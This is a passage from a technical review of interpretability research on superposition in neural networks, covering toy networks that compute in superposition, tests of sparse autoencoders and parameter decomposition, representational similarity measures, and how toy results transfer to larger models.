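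A second neuron corrects the larger error. It responds to positive values of feature 1 and has a strong negative weight to output 2. A weight of −4 exactly cancels the interference, and a more negative weight makes the sum negative, which the output ReLU sets to zero. Errors remain when both features are active. If both equal 1 and the inhibiting weight is −4, the shared neuron adds 3 to output 2, the inhibiting neuron subtracts 4, and the neuron for positive values of feature 2 adds 1. The output is 0 instead of 1. As in the storage networks, sparsity makes such errors rare.

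The unequal weights put most of the interference in one output, so one inhibiting neuron is enough, whereas equal weights would require inhibition at both outputs. The pattern saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also does something else, because otherwise the two neurons could handle one feature each. Elhage and colleagues found two instances of the pattern, along with a few weights that it doesn't explain.

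### A hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

Computation in superposition usually means computing more non-linear functions than a network has neurons, which is possible only if the inputs are sparse. The clearest test is a task that would normally take one neuron per feature. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues built such a task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test a method for splitting a network's weights into components.

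One network has 100 input features with values between −1 and 1, and its target for each is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix W_E assigns each feature a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. Fifty ReLU neurons read from this space and add their results back into it, and the transpose of W_E turns the sum into 100 outputs. Since the sum still includes the embedded input, it seems to supply the xᵢ part of the target already, which would leave the neurons to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

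A network that used each neuron for only one feature could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored feature adds an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the naive loss, averaged over all 100 features, is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06. It also treated all the features roughly alike, with several shared neurons contributing to each one, so it appeared to compute in superposition. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, and that "compressed computation", their name for the task, might be a subtly different phenomenon.

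Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a flaw in the task. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of both papers, so this was partly a correction from within the same group. The flaw is that the xᵢ part does not come through cleanly. Without the neurons, the network outputs W_EᵀW_E x, and 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular. Each output therefore picks up a small share, typically about 3% in size, of every other active input. To reach the target, the neurons have to produce

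ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain network with 50 neurons directly on these labels and got the same results as the original.

They then set M to zero, so that the labels were exactly ReLU(x). On sparse inputs, the network no longer beat the naive loss. Mixing could still have helped training find a good solution that would also work without it, so they trained a network with mixing and then continued its training on the clean labels. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level, whereas a network that really computed 100 ReLUs should have kept its advantage.

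The advantage also depended on the size of the entries in M. The loss fell as the typical entry grew from zero to about 0.03, and rose again for larger values. Replacing M with a random matrix gave similar results, and a random symmetric matrix matched the original almost exactly. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs and have no error bars.

### Why mixing makes the task easier

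Linear algebra supports the control experiment for very sparse inputs. When only feature j is active, with a positive value, the hidden activations equal that value times the positive parts of feature j's input weights. For these inputs, the network therefore acts as a 100 × 100 matrix. This matrix has a rank of at most 50, because everything passes through 50 neurons, but to fit clean labels it should equal the identity. Any matrix of rank at most 50 differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50, which gives exactly the naive loss. So no choice of weights can beat the naive loss when features are active one at a time.

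With mixing, the target matrix is I + M, which stretches some directions more than others. A matrix of rank 50 can reproduce the 50 most stretched directions and leave out the rest. For random directions like those of Braun and colleagues, a rough calculation gives a remaining squared error of about 29 instead of 50. Ignoring Mx for negative inputs adds about 10. The total of about 39 corresponds to a loss of about 0.065 per feature, close to the trained network's loss.

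This agrees with another finding by Bhagat and colleagues, that the neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of M. The explanation is still partial because it leaves out inputs with several active features. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights by hand from a factorisation of M. These weights beat the naive loss for some sizes of M, but they did not beat the trained network, and the researchers say they have not fully explained what that network learned.

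On dense inputs, networks could beat the naive loss even with clean labels. They computed about half the ReLUs, and for the rest they used the other active features to imitate a constant offset. The network with a hidden ReLU used the same substitute for a bias.

### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the task of computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons but removed the source of the mixing. Their network had no biases and no ReLU on its outputs. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average. When they trained the network on squared error, it again learned only half the features. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

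The limit on rank helps explain why. Suppose the network treats all features alike, and a feature that is active alone with a value of 1 produces an output of d in its own position. With half as many neurons as features, the squares of the false signals in the other 99 outputs must add up to at least d² on average. The squared error is then at least

(1 − d)² + d²

The average error with sharing is lowest at d = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. A network that learns half the features perfectly and drops the rest has the same average error. Sharing therefore has no advantage when one feature is active, and it adds interference when several are.

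With the fourth power, small errors count for much less. If the false signals are equal in size, the error is

(1 − d)⁴ + d⁴/99

The minimum is about 0.006, at d ≈ 0.82, while the naive solution still has an error of 1/2. A network trained on this loss does better by making many small errors than a few large ones. Its outputs should also be somewhat too low, because lower outputs leak less into the others. In the trained network, the output for a positive value was about 0.81 times the correct output.

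The advantage was smaller in the actual experiment, where several features could be active at once, but the naive solution still had 28 times the trained network's loss, and a version that also imitated a bias had 26 times. All the exponents the researchers tried between 2.5 and 8 had an effect similar to that of the fourth power. For these exponents, the standard deviation of the error across features was 3% to 5% of its mean, compared with about 100% for squared error.

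Unlike the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the storage networks and the absolute-value network share neurons or dimensions under squared error. One reason is that they have a bias and a ReLU on their outputs, which can remove small false signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has to leave those signals in its output.

### A binary code over neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out most of how the trained network does this. Its input weights fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to five to seven neurons, which the researchers call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A positive feature value activates the codeword neurons, and the ReLU sets the slightly negative inputs of the other neurons to zero. A negative value turns off the codeword neurons and produces at most a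 weak response in the rest.

There are about two million ways to choose five neurons out of 50, so it is easy to give 100 features different codewords. It is harder to keep the codewords from overlapping. Two random codewords share an average of 0.5 neurons, and each shared neuron carries part of one feature's signal into the other's output.

The output weights are nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the encoding. Flattened into vectors, the output weights and this pseudoinverse have a cosine similarity of 0.996. Because the codewords overlap little, the pseudoinverse is close to the transpose of the input weights, so the output for each feature depends mainly on the neurons in its codeword. When the researchers replaced the trained output weights with the scaled pseudoinverse, the loss rose by only 15%.

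One test of whether codewords identify features is to take the activations produced by one feature and place them on the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, this made the second feature's output the largest. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in the weights, because it shows that changing which neurons are active changes the output as predicted.

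The researchers also rebuilt the network from its codewords and just three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. The result had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. They then replaced the learned codewords with ones they had generated themselves:

| Codewords of five neurons | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
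| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Every neuron used equally often | 1.67 |
| Every neuron used equally often, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

The best hand-made code did slightly better than the learned codewords reduced to three numbers, so the exact choice of neurons matters little as long as the work is spread evenly and the overlaps are small.

The remaining 12% or so comes from differences between individual weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The researchers haven't explained the rest, and some variation remained even when they fitted individual weights to a code that used every neuron equally. Adding the random 1,000-dimensional embedding back didn't change the solution, which confirms that the embedding was harmless once the mixing was gone. A larger network with 1,000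 features and 500 neurons also spread its error over all the features, but the researchers checked only its errors, not its code.

This is good evidence that a trained network can compute more ReLUs than it has neurons. The evidence covers only approximate answers from one layer, with independent features and a loss chosen to favour this kind of solution.

### Learning a Bloom filter

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim name one other recent network that learned to compute in superposition through training, from Gibson's *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026). Shi and colleagues also count the absolute-value network. Each input to Gibson's network is a mixture of a few tokens, with random positive weights, from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The network has to give all the tokens in the mixture the same probability and all the others almost none, so it must detect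 which tokens are present and discard their weights.

A Bloom filter is a compact way to record a set. Each possible item is assigned a fixed group of positions in a row of bits, and this group is called the item's hash. To record a set, you switch on every position in the hashes of its members. To look up an item, you check whether all of its positions are on. Members always pass this check, but a non-member sometimes passes too, because other items have switched on all of its positions.

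Gibson found that the trained network gives each token a binary hash over the hidden neurons. When the hashes of the tokens in the mixture are added, the sums are larger where hashes overlap or a token has a high weight, and the hidden layer flattens these sums into a narrow range. A ReLU can do this because v − ReLU(v − c) equals v when v is below c and equals c when v is higher. Each token's score then depends on how much of its hash is switched on.

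The network also makes the same kind of mistakes as a Bloom filter. In rare cases, it gave a substantial probability to a token that was not in the mixture, because the hashes of the other tokens had switched on every position in that token's hash. Tokens with all but one position switched on got a smaller probability. Overlap between the hashes of the tokens present helps because it leaves fewer positions switched on, which makes a false match less likely. In the storage networks, by contrast, overlap between independent features that are active together usually adds error.

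Both trained networks learned sparse binary codes, and neither was trained with a squared-error loss. Gibson's loss compares the network's probabilities with the correct ones. But the ReLU network has to return a value for each active feature, while Gibson's only has to identify the active ones. The ReLU network's output is nearly always slightly wrong. Gibson's is usually nearly right but occasionally includes a wrong token. Gibson's partial explanation of the weights accounts for the rarity of false matches but not for how evenly the network divides the probability.

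### What computing costs

In theory, a network needs many more neurons to compute features than dimensions to store them. If only a fixed number of on/off features can be active at once, the number of dimensions needed to store N of them grows only as log N. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for tasks such as rearranging the inputs or taking the AND of chosen pairs, the number of neurons needed to compute N new features grows at least as fast as √(N log N). For a million features, log N is about 14 and √(N log N) is about 3,700, ignoring constant factors.

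The proof counts how much information the parameters must hold. Suppose a network design can produce N outputs in any order, depending on its weights. Each of the N! possible orders needs different weights, so the weights must hold about N log N bits. A fixed number of layers with m neurons each has roughly m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must grow at least as fast as N log N. This limit doesn't apply to a stored vector because it only has to record which features are active, while the weights that compute new features must specify how each one depends on the inputs.

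This limit applies to a design that can perform every task in such a family, but one particular task may need far fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a layer, constructed by Hänni and colleagues (2024), that computes the AND of every pair of N on/off inputs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of a particular pair, you average the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs can also activate some of these neurons, but this is uncommon when the inputs are sparse, and averaging reduces the error.

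For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the number of neurons this construction needs grows only as (log N)⁸. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √N. These formulas describe growth and are of little use for estimating the size of a real layer, since (log₂ N)⁸ is already about 25 billion for a million inputs.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their lower limit, using about √N log N neurons. It gives exact answers when at most two inputs are active, and it can feed its results into further layers without accumulating errors. Allowing more active inputs makes the network considerably larger.

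Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their trained network is probably an example of the codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, since both connect each neuron to a small subset of the features. But the tasks differ, and 100 functions on 50 neurons are too few to test how the required network size grows. The constructions also show only that suitable weights exist. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs and reported that they learned dense circuits. *Computation in Superposition*, a post about two handcrafted models, reports that a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames only partly used the handcrafted mechanism.

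Even an untrained network can contain such functions. Shi and colleagues report another result by Hänni and colleagues, that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair from a suitable layer with random weights, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. A successful probe for an AND therefore doesn't show that training produced it or that later layers use it. To test whether later layers use it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected, as in the codeword swap.

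## Toy networks as tests of interpretability methods

Toy networks show how networks store and compute features, but researchers also use them to test several interpretability methods that are meant to find a network's features. Researchers know a toy network's features in advance, so they can check a method's results against them. Sometimes they skip the network and generate hidden vectors directly, as sums of directions they chose themselves.

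### Values, directions and mechanisms

A method might recover a feature's value on each input, the direction Wᵢ that stores the feature, or the mechanism (the part of the weights that handles the feature). Recovering one doesn't guarantee recovering the others.

A probe can recover a feature's value exactly without finding the direction along which the network stores it. Suppose a network stores two features along unit-length directions W₁ and W₂, 60 degrees apart. A readout perpendicular to W₂ is unaffected by feature 2, so with the right scale it returns the value of feature 1 exactly, but it points 30 degrees away from W₁.

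The reverse happens in the two-feature network with W = [1, −1]. Anyone can read both directions from the weights, but no method can recover the two features' values from h when they cancel.

Finding a feature's correct values and direction doesn't reveal the mechanism, because the network may never use that feature. For example, a researcher can read ANDs from a layer with random weights. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

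### Recovering known directions

The sparse autoencoder is a popular method for finding feature directions. It is a separate small network that takes a hidden vector h and computes

c = ReLU(Eh + e)

h′ = Dc

The entries of c are called latents, and there are usually more of them than hidden dimensions. Each column of D is a learned direction of length 1. Training minimises the squared error between h′ and h plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the latents, so that only a few latents are active on each input. Researchers hope that the columns of D will align with the true feature directions.

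In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover known features. They generated 256-dimensional vectors, each combining about five of 512 random feature directions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To score a result, they found each true direction's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction, then averaged over the true directions.

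For λ between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. This held with as many latents as features and with eight times as many, although more latents needed a larger penalty. The result slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the vectors well using the wrong directions. That did happen when λ was too small. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports that its attempt and two others reproduced the result.

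The penalty still distorts the latents' values. A reader of the 2022 report gave a simple example, in which a single latent with value c has to reproduce the number 2, with a penalty equal to c. The sum of the squared error and the penalty, (c − 2)² + c, is lowest at c = 1.5, so the latent's value is too low even though its direction is right.

Sharkey and colleagues then turned to a six-layer language model with a width of 256, where they had no true directions to compare with. They looked for three signs that had accompanied good recovery on the synthetic data:

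- latents that never activate, which appear once there are more latents than features
- a range of λ over which both parts of the loss hardly change
- agreement between autoencoders of different sizes, which should be highest when the smaller one has the right size

The researchers couldn't tell whether they had found the model's features, because even the largest autoencoders had no inactive latents, the loss had no obvious peak to indicate the right size, and autoencoders of different sizes often learned quite different directions. They suggested several reasons, including too few latents, too little training, noise in the activations, and features that don't have a single fixed direction.

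One of them later wrote that he strongly suspected the cause was too little training. A follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, used a much smaller language model and produced plots much more like those for the synthetic data. It tentatively estimated that a layer of 64 neurons had between 512 and 1,024 features.

### When the training objective prefers the wrong answer

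Sparse autoencoders can also fail on data containing only clean, sparse features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such failures, absorption and hedging, citing work by Chanin and others. Two features are enough to show why each can happen.

Suppose feature 1 is "animal" and feature 2 is "dog", so feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is. Their directions are perpendicular, and active features have a value of 1. An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct every input exactly in at least two ways:

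| Learned directions | Latents for other animals | Latents for dogs | Sum of latents for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ and W₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| W₁ and (W₁ + W₂)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second row has the smaller penalty, so training leads to it instead of the correct answer, and more data wouldn't help. This error is called absorption, because the dog latent has taken over part of the animal feature. The animal latent points exactly along W₁, but it doesn't activate for any dog. If a fifth of the animals are dogs, it misses a fifth of the animals despite a perfect cosine similarity. The dog latent's cosine similarity with W₂ is only 0.71.

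Hedging happens when there are too few latents. Suppose the autoencoder has only one latent for these two features, and half the animals are dogs. If the latent points along W₁, it reconstructs the other animals exactly but leaves a squared error of 1 for dogs, which averages 0.5 over all animals. The best latent is a mixture of the two features, tilted 32 degrees from W₁ towards W₂, which reduces the average error to 0.19. If the features were independent, with feature 1 active on 5% of inputs and feature 2 on 2.5%, the best tilt would be about 3 degrees.

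In this example, neither size works, because one latent produces hedging and a second makes absorption possible. The 2022 data had correlations but no strict hierarchy of this kind, which may be one reason recovery looked so good. Sharkey and colleagues did expect an autoencoder with too few latents to learn combinations of correlated features, or only the most common features.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

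Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, with far more features per dimension than in 2022. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated the features independently, about 20 at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data.

They compared four recent designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, so some inputs get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for its latents, and Matryoshka arranges its latents in a hierarchy.

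When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for instance, learned a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors. When activation probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%.

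Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features. A rough calculation supports this. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeatedly choosing the best direction for the remainder, up to a total of 20 directions, leaves about 8% of the squared length unaccounted for. A large enough set of random directions can therefore reconstruct most vectors well. An autoencoder chooses its latents in one step and can't search this thoroughly, but reaching 70% doesn't require such a thorough search.

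When features had unequal frequencies, the autoencoders recovered a low percentage of them, but mainly the most common ones. The most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK therefore missed more than half of the features but, if the ones it found were the most common, only about 1% of activations. That may be enough for describing typical inputs, but not for finding a feature that matters because it is rare.

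### Easy and hard tests

The results from 2022 and 2026 differ partly because the 2026 test was harder. One way to compare the tests is by the number of dimensions compressed sensing needs, which grows as k log(n/k) for n features with k active. The 2022 test had 512 features with five active, so k log(n/k) is 23, and its vectors had 256 dimensions, about eleven times that number. The 2026 test had 3,200 features with 20 active, so k log(n/k) is 101, but its vectors had only 100 dimensions.

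Failure on easy data is strong evidence against the claim that a method can find the features of any network. Such a method should find features that are sparse, independent and stored along fixed directions, because it was designed for those conditions. The 2026 data met these conditions but were very crowded, so failure on them is weaker evidence than failure on the 2022 data would have been. The test is still informative because TopK succeeded with equal frequencies, which shows that the directions could be recovered from the data, although three designs failed to recover them.

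Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. Correlations may make the test harder, but real activations may also be less crowded, which would make it easier. Their autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 were active at once, in 2,304 dimensions. If the true numbers of features are similar, the model has 1.3 to 4.2 times k log(n/k) dimensions, where n is the number of features and k is the number active at once. The synthetic test had about 1 times k log(n/k).

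When the synthetic data is easy, a method's success is weaker evidence than its failure. Recovering independent random directions shows that a method works on real activations only if they have the same form, and whether they do is one of the things researchers want to find out. The 2022 autoencoder scored almost perfectly on synthetic data, but its developers still couldn't tell whether it had worked on a small language model.

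### Scores that near-random directions can match

The true features of real models are unknown, so researchers judge autoencoders trained on these models by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked these scores using autoencoders whose training was partly restricted. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A third version fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine the inputs that activate each latent.

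The version with limited movement scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders. With about 160 active latents on Gemma-2-2B, it explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder. Another language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. These predictions were right 88% of the time for the version with limited movement and 90% for a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder. In a test of whether researchers could edit one fact about a subject without disturbing others, the version with limited movement did at least as well as the fully trained one.

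A direction that satisfies the cosine similarity limit of 0.8 can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, nearly thirty times the typical value for two random directions in that space. The constrained version may therefore have learned something about the model's features.

Completely fixed directions, a stricter comparison, did worse on some scores. They explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on the editing test, against 0.72–0.74 after full training. But when researchers used a single latent to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news article, fixed directions were right 70% of the time, the same as trained ones, with about 225 active latents. Korznikov and colleagues explain that, with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

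In a related test, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders scored broadly the same whether the language model was trained or still had its random starting weights. A high score therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder found something the model had learned. Korznikov and colleagues say their own results are meant to criticize the scores rather than to judge sparse autoencoders, and suggest that new designs should at least clearly beat the near-random versions.

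### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition tries to find a network's mechanisms by splitting its weights instead of its activations. The pieces should add up to the original weights, each piece should be simple, and as few as possible should be used on any one input. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD piece is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of compute. Researchers also have to choose in advance a fixed number of pieces to use per input, and APD uses gradients to estimate which pieces matter.

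Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced this with a cheaper method, SPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which is a column multiplied by a row:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

The row V_c determines which inputs the piece responds to, and the column U_c determines where in the hidden space it writes the result.

The set-up of the ReLU output model determines the correct pieces. There should be one for each feature, with Wᵢ in column i and zeros elsewhere. If feature i is inactive, removing its piece hardly changes the output.

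Requiring the pieces to add up to W doesn't single out this answer, because W has rank m and so can also be written as a sum of m rank-one matrices. Suppose there are 40 features in ten dimensions, each active with probability 0.05. At least one feature is active on 87% of inputs, and a split into ten pieces would generally need all ten on those inputs, for an average of 8.7 pieces per input. The correct split has 40 pieces but needs only two per input on average.

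To find a split that needs few pieces, SPD trains a small extra network for each piece. This network predicts the piece's causal importance g on the current input, a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, and trains the pieces so that the output still matches the original network's. When g = 0, the piece can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1, so the output can't depend on it. A penalty on g keeps it low where this doesn't change the output.

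Bushnaq and colleagues first tried this on a network with five features in two dimensions, starting with 20 pieces. Five pieces came to match the five columns of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The method also recovered all the columns in the network with 40 features and ten dimensions. In both networks, the average cosine similarity between the recovered and correct columns was 1.000. The recovered columns averaged 0.993 times the correct length in the smaller network and 1.010 times in the larger one, whereas APD's columns had been about 10% too short.

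They then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ. All inputs with active features pass through this matrix, so it should split into only m pieces that are nearly always needed together, rather than one per feature. SPD found this decomposition for both sizes of network, while APD failed. The result matters because methods related to sparse autoencoders can keep dividing such a step into ever finer parts as researchers give them more latents.

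The two methods disagreed about the compressed-computation network, where APD had split the output weights into 100 pieces and SPD found a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues now think SPD's answer is more accurate, partly because it more closely matches how the original network uses its neurons, and they attribute APD's answer to a poor setting. But nobody knew the right answer in advance, so this part of the experiment can't test the methods the way the ReLU output model can.

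The ReLU output model is also a favourable case for SPD. Its input is the list of feature values, so each correct piece responds to a single input coordinate. In the middle of a language model, by contrast, weight matrices receive vectors that already mix features. Even in toy networks with two or three layers, SPD's results depended on the random starting values. Researchers also have to group the rank-one pieces into larger mechanisms, which was easy here only because they knew the correct groups.

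### Comparing two networks

Other methods measure how similar two networks are, or how similar a network is to a brain, by comparing their activations on the same inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one system also do so in the other. Linear regression measures how well one system's activations predict the other's.

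Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that all three depend on how the networks pack their features as well as on which features they store. The reason is that the dot product between the hidden vectors of two inputs x and y is xᵀWᵀWy. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and zero mean, and with many inputs, the RSA and linear CKA scores for networks A and B both approach

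Tr(G_A G_B) / √(Tr(G_A²) Tr(G_B²)), where G = WᵀW

The score is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, each flattened into a vector. Rotating a network's hidden space therefore doesn't affect the score, but changing which features overlap does.

For example, suppose two networks store the same four features in two dimensions as antipodal pairs. One pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. They store the same features equally well, but the formula gives a similarity of 0.5. It gives a higher similarity, 0.75, for two networks with four dimensions and no overlap between feature directions, where one stores features 1 to 4 and the other stores features 2 to 5, even though these networks share only three of their four features.

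The effect is larger when there are many features per dimension. If the networks compress n features into m dimensions with independent random matrices, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n), so two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions score about 0.09. With eight features active at a time (k = 8), 100 dimensions is 2.6 times k log(n/k), so sparse recovery may well succeed despite the low score. Liu, Issa and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations, and also found pairs with fewer shared features that scored higher than pairs with identical ones. They point out that the scores correctly measure how similar the activations are, but it is a mistake to read them as the share of features that two networks have in common.

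Comparing recovered features instead of raw activations largely fixes this. Liu, Issa and colleagues trained pairs of networks to compress and recover 1,024 known features, using a decoder that kept only the 32 or 64 largest outputs. When the networks were wide enough for recovery, the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly. Autoencoders trained without access to the true features did nearly as well.

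They found a similar improvement for most pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of image models. This is weaker evidence, because they trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly, with an objective that included reconstructing one model's activations from the other's latents. The encoder is also non-linear, which gives it an advantage over a linear comparison of raw activations whether or not the models use superposition. The random matrices in the simulations are an extreme case. Networks trained on the same correlated data tend to arrange their features alike, so their raw scores should fall less.

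## Checking the toy results against larger trained networks

Before applying a toy result to a language model or an image classifier, researchers have to ask whether the larger network meets the conditions that produced the result. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about this in 2022. Their main evidence for the toy networks' relevance was that the predictions matched what researchers had already observed about polysemantic neurons. They expected superposition to carry over to larger networks, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons and perhaps the link to adversarial examples. They were much less certain about the geometric shapes and the sudden steps during training.

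### The assumptions one at a time

| Assumption in the basic toy network | In larger trained networks |
|---|---|
| Features are sparse | Plausible for language, doubtful for some algorithmic tasks |
| Features are independent | False |
| Each feature has one straight direction | Fits many known features, but not all |
| Researchers know every feature | True only in special cases, such as a classifier's classes |
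| Each feature has a fixed importance | Little direct evidence |
| The task is to reproduce the input | Rarely true, but superposition doesn't depend on it |

**Sparse features.** In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest had 34 million latents, about 12 million of which activated at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, or about one in 40,000 of those 12 million. This is weaker evidence for sparse features than it looks, because the training penalised active latents, which lowered the number. The autoencoders also left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and denser features could account for some of it.

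A task without sparse features gives a more useful test, because the toy account predicts no superposition there. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) squeezed the activations of small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences into fewer and fewer dimensions. By their estimate, the networks used about 12 features for reversing and 10 for sorting. When the number of dimensions dropped below that, the networks failed instead of packing in more features than dimensions. The researchers think this is probably because these tasks keep the same features active on most inputs, but they did not vary the sparsity to check.

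**Independent features.** Words in real text occur together in patterns, and image classes are related too. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starting weights and measured how much the directions for each pair of classes overlapped. These overlaps had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between runs, and similar classes, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions. In their toy networks, the corresponding correlation was below 0.2 for independent inputs and at least 0.80 for the most strongly correlated ones. In this respect, the classifiers look much more like the toy networks trained on correlated data.

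Researchers have found directions in language models for the language of a text and for geographic locations, and in other networks for the state of a board game. Changing activations along these directions changes the output as expected. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures of the bridge as well as to text, although they trained their sparse autoencoder only on text. These are good examples of features with one direction, but a sparse autoencoder can only return directions, so its results can't show that every feature has one.

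Some features can't be represented along a single direction. Bereska and colleagues cite Engels and others (2024), who found that language models arrange some concepts of time in circles, which need two dimensions. If the days of the week were placed along a single direction, for example, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. On a circle, day k can have the coordinates cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), which puts every day between the correct two.

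You could also describe the circle as seven ordinary features whose directions lie in one plane. The two descriptions differ when several days are active at once. The directions for Monday and Wednesday add up to 1.25 times the direction for Tuesday, so a readout would give Tuesday. This would be severe interference if the days were seven separate features, but a single circular feature takes only one position at a time, so packing the days into a plane does no harm. The basic toy network can't be used to distinguish these cases, because each of its features is a single number by construction. Correlated single-number features can also settle into a circle, as the months did in the networks trained on Wikipedia text, so a circle alone doesn't show which description is right.

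Curved features also make features harder to count. An autoencoder has to cover a curve with several straight directions, and a larger autoencoder can use more of them, so the count depends partly on the autoencoder's size.

Researchers know a toy model's features in advance, but they can usually only estimate a trained network's features, as Shi and colleagues point out. Templeton and colleagues call their own set incomplete. Estimates of the number of features also vary with the method. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues saw 21,000 latents activate, but they estimated 5,600 effective features using a measure that gives less weight to rare and weak latents.

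The output layer of a classifier is an exception because it has one row of weights for each class, and researchers know what every class means. Stevinson and colleagues therefore studied this layer, although it leaves out everything the network represents besides its final answer.

Unlike the toy models, a language model has no fixed importance weights assigned to its features. A feature matters only through what later layers do with it. Bereska and colleagues found that the latents' shares of the total activation in Pythia-70M followed a power law. This is consistent with a few features mattering much more than most, but a strongly active feature need not have a large effect on the loss.

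Another network was trained to add numbers modulo 53. It memorised the answers at first, and the number of effective features dropped sharply when it began to get sums right that it had not seen in training. The features that helped it memorise were probably of little use afterwards, so a single list of importance weights could not describe the whole of training.

The basic toy networks are trained to reproduce their input, whereas a real network can discard whatever its task doesn't need. The absolute-value networks showed that superposition can occur on other tasks too. So did the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, which gave the classes overlapping directions although they only had to pick one class.

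### What a resemblance can prove

These mismatches limit how researchers can test for superposition in large networks, but they don't rule it out. Researchers can trace an effect in a toy network back to the overlap between two known features, but in a large network they can usually see only that an effect resembles the one in the toy network.

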